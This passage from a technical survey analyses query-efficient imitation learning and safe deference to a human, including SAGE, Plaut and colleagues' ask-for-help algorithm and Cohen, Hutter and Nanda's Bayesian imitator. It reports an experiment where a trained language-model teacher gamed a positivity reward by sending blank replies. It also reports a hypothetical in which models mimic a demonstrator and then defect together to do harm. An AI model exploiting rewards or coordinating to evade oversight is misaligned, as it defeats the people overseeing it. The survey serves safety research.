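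How often the learner asks in practice therefore has to be measured by experiment. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used 40,000 Reuters news stories and the 50 most common categories, with one yes-or-no question per category. They scored the algorithms by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged stories that belong in a category with the share of the category's stories that the algorithm flags. At seven query rates between 29% and 72%, asking on close calls worked better than asking at random, although the advantage shrank as the rate rose. To reach an F-measure of 0.65, the basic algorithm asked for about 60% of the answers and the self-tuning version for about 74%. A "second-order" version, which also uses the correlations between inputs, needed only about 9%, and the researchers could not clearly explain why. Nobody had chosen the stories to fool the algorithms, so these rates are weak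 evidence of how often the algorithms would ask on hostile inputs.

### Bounding the queries as well

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) also bounds the number of queries, and it allows more general models and a demonstrator whose answers vary. Its algorithm, SAGE, fits a model to the answers it has received and predicts the most probable reply. It queries if any other model that fits those answers about as well differs enough to change the prediction. Suppose the fitted model gives a 70% chance that the doctor would call. If the other models range from 60% to 80%, the assistant predicts a call without asking, but if one of them gives 45%, it asks.

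Regret here is the number of times the learner's answer differs from the doctor's, minus the number for someone who always gives her most probable answer. With high probability, for any sequence of $T$ inputs and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\text{regret}\lesssim\min_{\varepsilon}\Big(\varepsilon T_\varepsilon+\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big),\qquad \text{queries}\lesssim\min_{\varepsilon}\Big(T_\varepsilon+\frac{R\,E_\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

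- $T_\varepsilon$ is the number of inputs on which the doctor is nearly undecided, because the probabilities of her two likeliest answers differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The learner may have to ask about all of them, but choosing the less likely of the two costs it at most $\varepsilon$ in regret.
- $R$ measures how much worse the fitted predictions are, in total, than those of the best model in the class. It is about $\log N$ for $N$ models and about $d\log T$ for linear models with $d$ weights.
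- $E_\varepsilon$ is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of inputs that can keep surprising the learner. For each input in the sequence, some model nearly matches the truth on all the earlier inputs but differs from it by more than $\varepsilon$ on this one. The eluder dimension is at most $N-1$ for $N$ models and roughly $d$ for linear ones.

If the models are linear with ten weights, there are a million inputs, and the doctor's preference is always clearer than 0.2, the formulas give a regret of about 700 and about 35,000 queries, or 3.5% of the inputs. With 1,000 arbitrary models instead, the regret is only about 35, but the query bound rises to about 170,000. An adversary can also make the query bound useless by sending only messages on which the doctor is undecided, since $T_\varepsilon$ then equals $T$.

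The gap between few mistakes and many queries is partly unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of $\sqrt T$ models in which any learner that makes fewer than $\sqrt T$ queries has a regret of at least $\sqrt T$ for some demonstrator with clear preferences. With a million inputs, a learner that makes fewer than a thousand queries can therefore have a regret of at least a thousand. The construction resembles the example of the doctor with one strange exception, because each model departs from the truth mainly on a single input. It draws the inputs at random from a fixed distribution, so the result holds even when no adversary orders them.

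Random inputs do help with other classes. Sekhari and colleagues give a second algorithm for random inputs, with a query bound that replaces the eluder dimension with a quantity that is never larger. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) also assume random inputs when they study the choice between calling a costly expert and guessing without feedback.

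The proof for SAGE shows more than its theorem states. With high probability, the true model always remains among those that fit the answers, so whenever SAGE doesn't ask, it predicts the doctor's most probable answer. All its regret comes from steps on which it asks, because in this setting it must commit to an answer before seeing hers. If the doctor handled those messages herself, SAGE would come close to KWIK's accuracy on each prediction. For classes with a small eluder dimension, a learner can therefore ask rarely and still be reliable on inputs chosen against it, but for other classes it may have to ask as often as a KWIK learner.

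### When mistakes change what comes next

An assistant that gives bad advice on Monday may face a sicker patient on Tuesday. Sekhari and colleagues therefore extend SAGE to imitation over episodes of $H$ steps, in which each action affects the next state, and call the result RAVIOLI. It runs a copy of SAGE for each step of the episode. Regret is now the reward that the demonstrator's best policy would have collected along its own path, minus what the learner collects along its path. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

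$$\min_\varepsilon\Big(H\sum_{h=1}^{H}T_{\varepsilon,h}+\frac{H}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}R_h\Big),$$

where $T_{\varepsilon,h}$ and $R_h$ are the earlier quantities for step $h$. The factor $H$ appears because one wrong action can spoil the rest of an episode. The query bound has the same form, with each $R_h$ multiplied by the eluder dimension for that step.

The count $T_{\varepsilon,h}$ includes only situations that the demonstrator's best policy would have reached. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver who knows what to do on an ordinary road but may hesitate in an emergency she would never have got into herself. If the learner gets into such an emergency, her hesitation doesn't add to $T_{\varepsilon,h}$.

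Queries are especially valuable when the demonstrator is noisy. Sekhari and colleagues prove that a learner that only studies recordings of a noisy demonstrator can need on the order of $2^H$ recordings for a task of $H$ steps, or about a million for 20 steps. With a class of the same size and equally clear preferences, RAVIOLI's regret bound grows only as $H^3$. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart, RAVIOLI matched learners that query throughout, with significantly fewer queries.

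### When one mistake is irreparable

In the imitation theorem, each episode starts afresh, so a single mistake can lose at most $H$ steps of reward. Without fresh starts, a learner can have a low average error and still be almost certain to cause a disaster. Suppose an assistant makes $\sqrt T$ mistakes in $T$ messages, which is 1,000 in the first million and 10,000 in the first hundred million. Its error rate falls tenfold, but if each mistake has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a patient, the chance that nobody has died falls from 37% to less than 0.005%. A fixed limit on total mistakes, such as the Perceptron's 100, is better, but an adversary can try to make those mistakes fall on the most dangerous messages.

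*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, replaces the sum of errors with a product. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability of getting through step $t$ without a catastrophe if the input is $x$ and the action is $y$, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run. Write $\pi^m$ for the demonstrator's policy and $y_t$ for the learner's choice, with the demonstrator's own action taking effect when the learner queries. Regret is then

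$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

If the doctor has a 99% chance of getting through the run safely and the assistant has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04. If the doctor herself would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, low regret is easy to achieve and doesn't show that the assistant is safe.

The learner never observes these probabilities, only what the doctor does when asked. The goal is for both total regret and the fraction of steps with a query to go to zero as $T$ grows. Although risk accumulates over a run, a longer run can have less total risk because the learner knows the planned length $T$ in advance and is more careful from the first step when $T$ is larger.

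### Borrowing advice from similar cases

To act safely on an input it has never asked about, the learner has to draw on what the doctor did in other cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call the assumption that allows this local generalization. There must be a constant $L$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every step $t$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The left side is the change in safety if the assistant treats patient $x$ the way the doctor treated patient $x'$, instead of the way she would treat $x$. The right side is $L$ times the distance between the two cases. The doctor may treat similar patients differently, as long as swapping their treatments does little harm.

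Plaut and colleagues illustrate the assumption with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that recorded only size. A better description would place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know this description or the value of $L$, but it needs to measure how far each new input is from the nearest relevant case it has asked about.

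Local generalization alone is not enough to guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In the worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the doctor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. The safe action in one section does not depend on which is safe in the others, so a query in one gives no information about the rest. There are many more sections than queries, so the learner has to guess in most sections. There are also far more steps than sections, so the small risks can add up.

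Suppose $L=1$ and the learner makes 1,000 queries over a million steps. With about 31,600 sections, each wrong action carries at most a 1 in 63,000 risk of catastrophe. But the learner is wrong on nearly half the steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 2%. With 100 million steps, 10,000 queries and a million sections, that chance falls to about four in a million.

The inputs in this construction are drawn uniformly at random from the interval, not chosen against the learner, and the result holds even if the learner knows all of them in advance. The learner fails because it has to consider too many possible doctors. Every pattern of safe and risky sections is possible, so what the doctor does in one section doesn't help predict what she will do in another.

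### An algorithm that becomes safe and self-sufficient

The positive theorem restricts the possible doctors to a class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. One of two sufficient conditions is a finite limit on the mistakes that an adversary can force (the Littlestone dimension). Under this condition, the theorem holds even if the adversary chooses the inputs freely.

The other condition is a finite VC dimension together with smoothed inputs. The adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input, but the distribution may not give any region more than $1/\sigma$ times its share of the input space. With $\sigma=0.01$, a region that makes up a millionth of the space gets a probability of at most one in 10,000. This matters for prescription cutoffs that can be any real number, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite. An adversary with full control can keep sending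 inputs from the shrinking gap in which the cutoff may still lie, whereas smoothed inputs are unlikely to land in that gap once it is small. Plaut, Zhu and Russell leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough in general when the adversary has full control.

Their algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar inputs. On each step, for a doctor who chooses between two actions:

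1. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries at random with a small fixed probability and, when it does, lowers the weights of the policies that got the doctor's action wrong.
2. On the other steps it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
3. The learner then looks for a similar input on which it asked for help and the doctor took the proposed action. If it finds one close enough, it follows the proposal. Otherwise it asks.

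The weights limit how often the learner disagrees with the doctor. The distance check limits the harm from each disagreement, because the learner only takes an action that the doctor took in a nearby case. The added risk of catastrophe is at most the number of disagreements times the harm from each. The regret and the query rate go to zero under either condition.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, shows that many standard learners can replace the weights, and its version gives simpler figures. In the example of the doctor who phones about exactly one kind of message out of an unlimited number, a KWIK learner may have to ask forever, but the Littlestone dimension is 1. If one number between 0 and 1 describes each message, $L=1$, and the run lasts a million steps, the expected number of disagreements is at most 32. Each adds at most 0.001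 to the risk, for a total of at most 3.2 percentage points. The learner asks for help on roughly 3% of steps, or a few times that depending on constants.

The learner may still get the doctor's one exception wrong. Under the local generalization assumption, this does little harm, because the learner has asked about a message within 0.001 of it and seen that she didn't call. The assumption therefore rules out a deadly exception among nearly identical harmless messages, which people designing a medical assistant might fear most. If such cases exist, the messages have to be described in a way that puts the deadly one far from the harmless ones.

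The figures get much worse when it takes more numbers to describe an input. With $n$ numbers, the query rate falls only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants:

| Numbers describing each input | Share of queries in a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 50 | 87% | $10^{102}$ |

For a class with Littlestone dimension 1 and $L=1$, the same percentages bound the added risk of catastrophe. The learner must collect advice from all over the input space, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with $n$. An adversary who spreads the inputs over a larger area also forces more queries. Language models typically represent a text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the theorem as it stands guarantees almost nothing for a real assistant. Plaut and colleagues expect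 that starting from an existing set of examples could significantly improve the bounds.

### Assumptions in place of a prior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid Bayesian inference mainly because the posterior is hard to compute in complex environments. Their algorithm starts with equal weights, which don't represent anyone's beliefs about the doctor. Its bound depends on the dimension of the whole class, so it doesn't get worse for a doctor the designer thought unlikely.

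The designer still has to know the policy class, and the doctor's real policy has to be in it. Her policy must also be fixed, with one action for each input, whereas Sekhari and colleagues let her answers vary. Computation remains a problem because the learner works with a finite set of policies that approximates the class. For a VC dimension of 5, one number per input and a million steps, the bound on the size of that set is about $10^{28}$.

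The similarity assumption largely takes the place of a prior, since it determines what the learner may conclude about inputs it hasn't asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that some such assumption is necessary. If any departure from the doctor's action meant certain catastrophe, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, which they prove is impossible in general even with a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs. The learner must also measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

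### Acting in a world without resets

An assistant that avoids catastrophe may still fail to help any patients. Plaut, Zhu and Russell asked whether a learner could also collect high reward when its actions have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt. Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. They compare the reward the learner collects with the reward the doctor would have collected by acting from the same starting point, so if the learner falls into a trap early, all the reward it loses afterwards counts against it. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so a learner could eventually ask about every one.

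The same algorithm works unchanged. Because the learner never sees a payoff, its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues use payoffs that represent the chance of moving into one set of states instead of another to show that the learner's path stays statistically close to the doctor's. If the guarantee limits the total risk to $r$, the lost reward is at most $(T+1)r$, because a learner that strays can lose at most the reward of the whole run. Since $r$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, so does the average loss per step.

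A small average loss can still mean a real chance of disaster. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner that has a 3% chance of choosing Hell on the first step and otherwise behaves perfectly has an average regret of about 3%, but in any single run it loses either nothing or almost everything.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the demonstrator. On each step, the learner either abstains, for a reward of zero, or follows an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Abstaining gives the learner no information, so it can only learn by taking risks. Their algorithm takes risks only within a distance of $\ln T$ from the familiar inputs, where a mistake is bad but not catastrophic. It divides that region into small cells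 and stops following the policy in a cell once the results show that doing so is harmful there. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero.

The distribution has to stay fixed as the run gets longer. Suppose every input in a run of $T$ steps lies at distance $T$ from the familiar ones. Following the policy might earn 1 each time, or it might lose about $LT$ on the first attempt. The learner can't tell which without trying, so no algorithm can guarantee vanishing average regret, as Liaw and Plaut prove. A learner that receives only unfamiliar inputs and has nobody to ask must never act if it is to stay safe.

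## What does a Bayesian imitator's query bound say, and for which humans?

The best-known query bound for a Bayesian imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It guarantees that queries become rare for every demonstrator in the model class, but the bound gets looser as the demonstrator's prior weight shrinks. A companion theorem guarantees that the imitator acts like the demonstrator, but it is useful only for demonstrators whose prior weight is well above a threshold α, which the designer has to set without knowing that weight.

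### Acting on the lowest plausible probability

On each step, the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda does the following:

1. It ranks the demonstrator models by posterior weight, which depends only on the queried steps.
2. It goes down the ranking and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the running total, meaning the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The models it keeps form the top set.
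3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, and it takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, it queries the demonstrator, who then picks the action.

Write $\Pi^\alpha_t$ for the top set at step $t$ and $\mathcal A$ for the set of actions. The probability of a query is then

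$$\theta_t = 1-\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha_t}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}).$$

In the earlier example, three models predict that a doctor asks a nauseous young woman about pregnancy in 90%, 50% and 10% of cases. After one answer, their posterior weights were 0.47, 0.39 and 0.13. Suppose α is 0.2. The second model's weight is 45% of the running total, so it stays in the top set, while the third's is 13%, so it drops out. Among the remaining models, the lowest probability of asking about pregnancy is 50%, and the lowest probability of not asking is 10%. The assistant therefore asks about pregnancy with probability 50%, leaves the question out with probability 10%, and queries the doctor with probability 40%. If α is 0.1, the third model stays, both lowest probabilities are 10%, and the assistant queries the doctor with probability 80%. When there are only two actions, the query probability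 is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions in the top set.

A smaller α makes the top set larger and queries more frequent. The set never contains more than 1/α models, because the model in tenth place, for example, can hold at most a tenth of the running total. The set may grow or shrink during a run, but the important thing is that its members come to agree, as Cohen explains in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the paper.

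The more usual Bayesian method averages the models' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Its total error grows only with $\log(1/w)$, but it gives some probability to every action that any model allows, including actions the doctor would never take. With the minimum, an action gets zero probability if any model in the top set gives it zero. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with higher probability than the doctor would.

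In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show what can happen without that veto. They trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, and limited how far it could drift from the original model's predictions. The trained teacher learned to send blank replies. The tighter of the two limits they tried allowed behavior that the original model would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers go silent even that often. The original model had apparently given this simple but unnatural behavior too much probability, and training exploited that error.

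Cohen and Hutter (2020) introduced the idea of planning around a set of top models in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their reward-seeking agent picks the plan that does best under the least favorable of its most probable world models. They proved that its query probability goes to zero, but not how fast, whereas the imitation theorem gives a quantitative bound on querying.

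### How rare queries become

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\le S,\qquad S=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The expectation is taken with the true demonstrator answering the queries, and the inequality holds for each person in the class and in every environment. Once the designer chooses α, the prior affects the bound only through $1/w$, so the bound is prior-weighted rather than prior-averaged.

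The cube appears because the imitator doesn't see most of the demonstrator's choices. If it saw them all, the sum of the squared disagreements in the top set would be finite, because each disagreement would be a chance to expose a wrong model. But the imitator sees an answer only with probability $\theta_t$, so a disagreement of size $\theta_t$ contributes $\theta_t\times\theta_t^2=\theta_t^3$ on average.

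Theorem 1 doesn't limit the total number of queries. Suppose the query probability at step $t$ is $t^{-1/2}$. The cubes of these probabilities never add up to more than about 2.6, but the expected number of queries grows without bound, reaching about 2,000 after a million steps and 20,000 after a hundred million. A KWIK learner, by contrast, has a fixed cap on its queries.

The theorem does limit how fast the total can grow. The expected number of queries in the first $T$ steps is the expected sum of the query probabilities. The average of a set of nonnegative numbers is never more than the cube root of the average of their cubes (a case of Jensen's inequality), so

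$$\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<T}\theta_t\Big]\le\Big(\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<T}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\Big)^{1/3}\le\Big(\frac ST\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Multiplying by $T$ gives at most $S^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ queries on average. If $S$ were 1,000, the imitator would query on an average of at most 10% of the first million steps and 1% of the first billion. When $T \le S$, the bound is useless because it allows a query on every step. Theorem 1 alone can't give a much better rate, since the sum of cubes is finite even for a query probability that falls only slightly faster than $t^{-1/3}$.

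The bound is stronger if every model predicts a single action with certainty. The query probability is then 0 when the top models agree and 1 when they disagree, because each action is then ruled out by at least one of them. Since 0 and 1 equal their own cubes, $S$ bounds the expected number of queries directly.

Unfortunately, $S$ is enormous. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models of the doctor, two possible actions, and α is $10^{-5}$, which Theorem 2 below requires for a 1% chance of failure. Then $S$ is about $5\times10^{19}$. For a class of this size, the KWIK method for noisy answers needs about 1.2 million queries, ignoring constant factors, to predict within 0.1 with the same chance of failure. Theorem 1 allows an average of up to $5\times10^{21}$ queries on steps where the top models differ by more than 0.1. But it also covers infinite classes, for which the KWIK formula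 gives no bound.

The proof shows where the bound's factor of $1/\alpha^3$ comes from. It starts with a posterior-weighted blend of the $n$ highest-ranked models and shows that the blend's squared errors add up to at most $6/w+3$. Each model in the top set makes up at least a fraction α of one of these blends, so its errors can be up to about $1/\alpha$ times as large, or $1/\alpha^2$ after squaring. Adding up the errors of as many as $1/\alpha$ models gives the third factor of $1/\alpha$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the cubic dependence unfortunate. They found only a roundabout proof and don't know whether a better one exists.

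The factor $1/w$ arises because wrong models can outrank the true one. If the true model has a prior weight of one in a thousand, up to a thousand models could start with at least that much weight. As Cohen points out in the discussion of the post, each wrong one could rank first in turn and make one wrong prediction before losing its place. Whether a better learner could avoid these errors is a separate question.

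### Keeping the true model in the top set

An imitator can satisfy Theorem 1 and still predict the doctor badly. Suppose α is 0.4 and the three models start with their original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second model holds only 37.5% of the running total (0.3 out of 0.8), which is below α, so the top set contains just the first model, which predicts that she asks about pregnancy in 10% of cases. With only one model in the set, there is no disagreement to trigger a query, so the assistant never queries and never updates its weights, even though she asks in 90% of cases. Its sum of cubed query probabilities is zero, which satisfies the theorem's bound.

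Theorem 2 gives the condition that rules this out. In every environment,

$$P\big(\text{the true model is in the top set at every step}\big)\ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

In the example, $\alpha/w$ is 2, so the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. If $\alpha$ were 0.002, the true model would stay in the top set throughout with probability at least 99%.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. For the 90% model, this starts at 1/0.2, or 5. When the assistant queries the doctor, there is a 90% chance that she asks about pregnancy, which lowers the inverse to 2.11, and a 10% chance that she doesn't, which raises it to 31. The average is 0.9 × 2.11 + 0.1 × 31, which is 5 again. The inverse may also jump at later queries, but it never rises on average.

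*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the inverse of the true model's posterior weight to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If you buy at 5, the price has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 500, because otherwise you could make money on average by waiting to sell at 500. An inverse of 500 is a posterior weight of 0.002, which is α in this example. A model with more weight than α is always in the top set. The paper also shows that this bound on how far the true model's weight can fall is tight.

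To keep the chance of failure below some δ, the designer should set α to $\delta w$ or less. But $w$ is the prior weight of the real doctor's policy, which the designer doesn't know, since knowing it would make the imitator unnecessary. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but give no general advice on estimating $w$.

A cautious designer can choose a tiny α, but the query bound then becomes much weaker. Substituting $\alpha=\delta w$ into Theorem 1 gives

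$$S\approx\frac{24\,|\mathcal A|}{\delta^3\,w^4}.$$

Halving the doctor's prior weight multiplies the bound by 16. Under the prior based on program length, the bound for a doctor who takes 100 more bits to describe is $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$, times as large.

If the designer fixes α in advance, different doctors get different guarantees. With two actions and an α of one in a million, the theorems give these figures:

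| Prior weight of the real doctor | Chance that her model ever leaves the top set | Limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | At most 0.001% | $5\times10^{20}$ |
| 0.001 | At most 0.1% | $5\times10^{22}$ |
| 0.00001 | At most 10% | $5\times10^{24}$ |
| 0.0000001 | No guarantee | $5\times10^{26}$ |

The last row is the most worrying. The assistant's queries to this doctor must still become rare in the long run, but neither theorem guarantees that it will have learned to act like her by then. The designer couldn't tell from the drop in queries whether it had.

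Bengio and colleagues tested how the choice of α affects a related system. A program repeatedly chose among ten options for a reward, but an explosion ended the episode if the reward exceeded a threshold. A guardrail used a top set drawn from up to 1,024 theories of the rewards and blocked any option that was too risky according to at least one theory in the set. It blocked very little when α was close to 1, so explosions were frequent, and nearly everything when α was close to 0, so the program rarely exploded but earned little reward. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. With the experiment's equal prior weights, the safety theorem applies only when α is below about 1/1,000, near the most restrictive end of the range. An imitator with α that low would hand most decisions back to the human.

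In the discussion of Cohen's post, one commenter imagines a group of models that copy the demonstrator until the true model has dropped out of the top set, and then all do something harmful at once. Cohen replies that this can't happen if α is low enough. While the models copy her exactly, every answer multiplies their weights and the true model's weight by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change. The true model is therefore still in the top set when the others depart from her behavior, and the disagreement can trigger a query. If α is too high, the true model may be outside the set from the start.

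### How closely events follow the doctor's

The other three theorems apply to runs in which the true model stays in the top set throughout. Call this event $E$. In such a run, the imitator's own probability for each action is never higher than the doctor's, and the differences add up to exactly $\theta_t$. Rare queries then imply accurate imitation, which makes Theorem 3 a short step from Theorem 1. Writing $\pi^i$ for the imitator's own probabilities and $\pi^d$ for the doctor's,

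$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\big|\pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})-\pi^d(a\mid h_{<t})\big|\Big)^{3}\;\Big|\;E\Big]\le\frac{S}{1-\alpha/w}.$$

Outside $E$, the top models may all agree on something the doctor would never do, and rare queries are no evidence of accuracy.

Theorems 4 and 5 compare whole histories instead of single steps, and they need the fairness condition, under which nobody responds differently depending on who chose an action. Both start from the fact that the total probability of an action, including the times when the doctor chooses it after a query, is at most $1+\theta_t$ times what it would be if she always acted herself. In the example with α at 0.2, the doctor leaves out the pregnancy question in 10% of cases. The assistant leaves it out on its own in 10% of cases and hands the case to her in another 40%, where she leaves it out 10% of the time.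 The total is 14%, or 1.4 times her own rate. While the assistant is still unsure, it can therefore make the doctor's occasional mistakes somewhat more common, but it never makes mistakes that she would never make.

Theorem 4 measures the difference between histories by the KL divergence. This is the average strength of the evidence, in someone's reading of the full record, that the imitator was acting and not the doctor. Over the first $T$ steps,

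$$\mathrm{KL}_T\le\frac{S^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}+\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha/w}.$$

The first term is a slightly larger version of the earlier bound on expected queries, because each step adds at most $\theta_t$ to the divergence. The total may keep growing, but the average per step goes to zero. The direction of the comparison also matters for safety, because it means that in these runs the imitator can't cause anything that would have been impossible with the doctor in charge, though it might fail to do something she would have done.

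Theorem 5 concerns a bad event $B$ that might happen within $T$ steps. Let $p$ be its probability when the doctor acts throughout, and $P$ the probability that the imitator is in charge, $B$ happens and the true model never leaves the top set. With $z=\big(T^2S/(27p)\big)^{1/3}$, the theorem is

$$P\le\frac{T^2S}{27\,\big(\log z-\log\log(1+z)\big)^3}.$$

$P$ goes to zero as $p$ does, but so slowly that the bound is informative only if $p$ is below $e^{-Q}$, where $Q=S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is the earlier bound on expected queries. If $Q$ were only 100, the doctor's own probability of causing the event would have to be below $4\times10^{-44}$, and below about $10^{-204}$ to guarantee that the imitator's probability is at most 1%. The bound is weak because Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, so the proof must cover the case where the bad event happens only in the rare runs in which the imitator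 stays unsure for much longer than usual.

For disasters that take a single action, the factor $1+\theta_t$ gives a much better guarantee, because it is never more than 2. Suppose the doctor has at most a one-in-a-million chance of prescribing a lethal dose in reply to any message, whatever has happened before. As long as the true model is in the top set, the assistant's chance is at most two in a million. Over 10,000 messages, the total risk is at most 2%, plus the $\alpha/w$ chance that the true model drops out. This bound doesn't depend on $S$. Theorem 5 is needed for disasters that the doctor avoids by never letting a dangerous situation develop.

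A commenter on Cohen's post asked for a simpler and stronger guarantee, that the imitator is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as the demonstrator to cause any given catastrophe. Cohen thought the approach could achieve this but hadn't proved it, and was 75% confident that the weakness was in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

### Half a million models of a travel agent

The paper's only experiment supports the view that the algorithm can do far better than its bound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who finds restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she gives four yes-or-no answers: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a look that suits Instagram. For each client and feature, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four features give twelve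 probabilities, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible agents, including the true one.

A client quits once some other set of tastes explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's real tastes do. A client who always insists on a Michelin star therefore quits after one recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

The researchers set α to $10^{-14}$ and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, or a query on 1.5% of steps, and no client ever quit. On most steps no client makes a request and all the models predict no action, so it is more informative to compare the queries with the roughly 12,300 requests. The number of queries was about 4% of the number of requests.

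In one run, the imitator was very cautious at first. At step 1,000, the true probability that the agent would answer "no, yes, no, yes" for the second client was 0.22. Models in the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. That value came from a description of the client's tastes about four million times less probable than the leading one, but α was small enough to keep it in the top set. The posterior weights that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda report for this step imply that the lowest probabilities for all possible answers added up to about 0.37. The imitator would therefore have queried the agent with a probability of about 63%, although the data already overwhelmingly favored one description.

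The same posterior weights fit a uniform prior, so $w$ is 1/531,441. The chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is then at most about one in 190 million. With 17 actions (sixteen combinations of answers, plus doing nothing), the query bound is

$$S=17\times10^{42}\times(24\times531{,}441+12)\approx2.2\times10^{50}.$$

No query probability can exceed 1, so the sum of cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768, and Theorem 1 therefore placed no restriction on this experiment. The expected sum of cubes is also at most the expected number of queries, so the bound was too high by a factor of at least $10^{47}$. A larger α of $10^{-8}$ would have kept the chance of losing the true model at about 0.5%, but $S$ would still have been about $2\times10^{32}$.

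The task was well suited to fast learning. Each answer gives evidence about four of the twelve probabilities at once, and most wrong models make wrong predictions all the time, not just on rare occasions. The requests were random rather than chosen to exploit the imitator's ignorance. The experiment therefore shows that the bound can be extremely loose, but not how often the imitator would query a real person, whose habits can't be described by twelve probabilities.

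### The remaining weaknesses

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say the two main weaknesses are the need for a good α and for a model class that contains the truth. They also regret the fourth power of $1/w$ and suggest reducing its effect by having the demonstrator act alone for the first $N$ steps, after which the designer could use the posterior as a new prior. Whenever half of the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one answer nearly doubles the weight of the true model. Twenty such answers would raise it about a millionfold, unless it approached one first.

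Pre-training fails if each wrong model differs from the doctor on only one message, as in the class of strange exceptions where a KWIK learner also fails. Each answer then eliminates at most one model, so the weight of the true model hardly rises. The argument for pre-training is informal and depends on how the wrong models in the class differ from the real person.

Computation is another obstacle. The imitator is computable if the class contains only programs that run in linear time, but nobody could run it on a class that large. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe efficient approximation of the method as an open question. They suggest that separately trained models might stand in for the top set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. Bengio and colleagues add that the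 top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

The most serious problem is the assumption that the true demonstrator is in the class. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is unrealistic in many settings. They think it plausible that if the closest model in the class rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they don't prove this. Later designs haven't removed the assumption. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent that hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls too low, and its analysis still assumes that the true environment has positive prior weight.

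## What changes when a bound is averaged over the prior?

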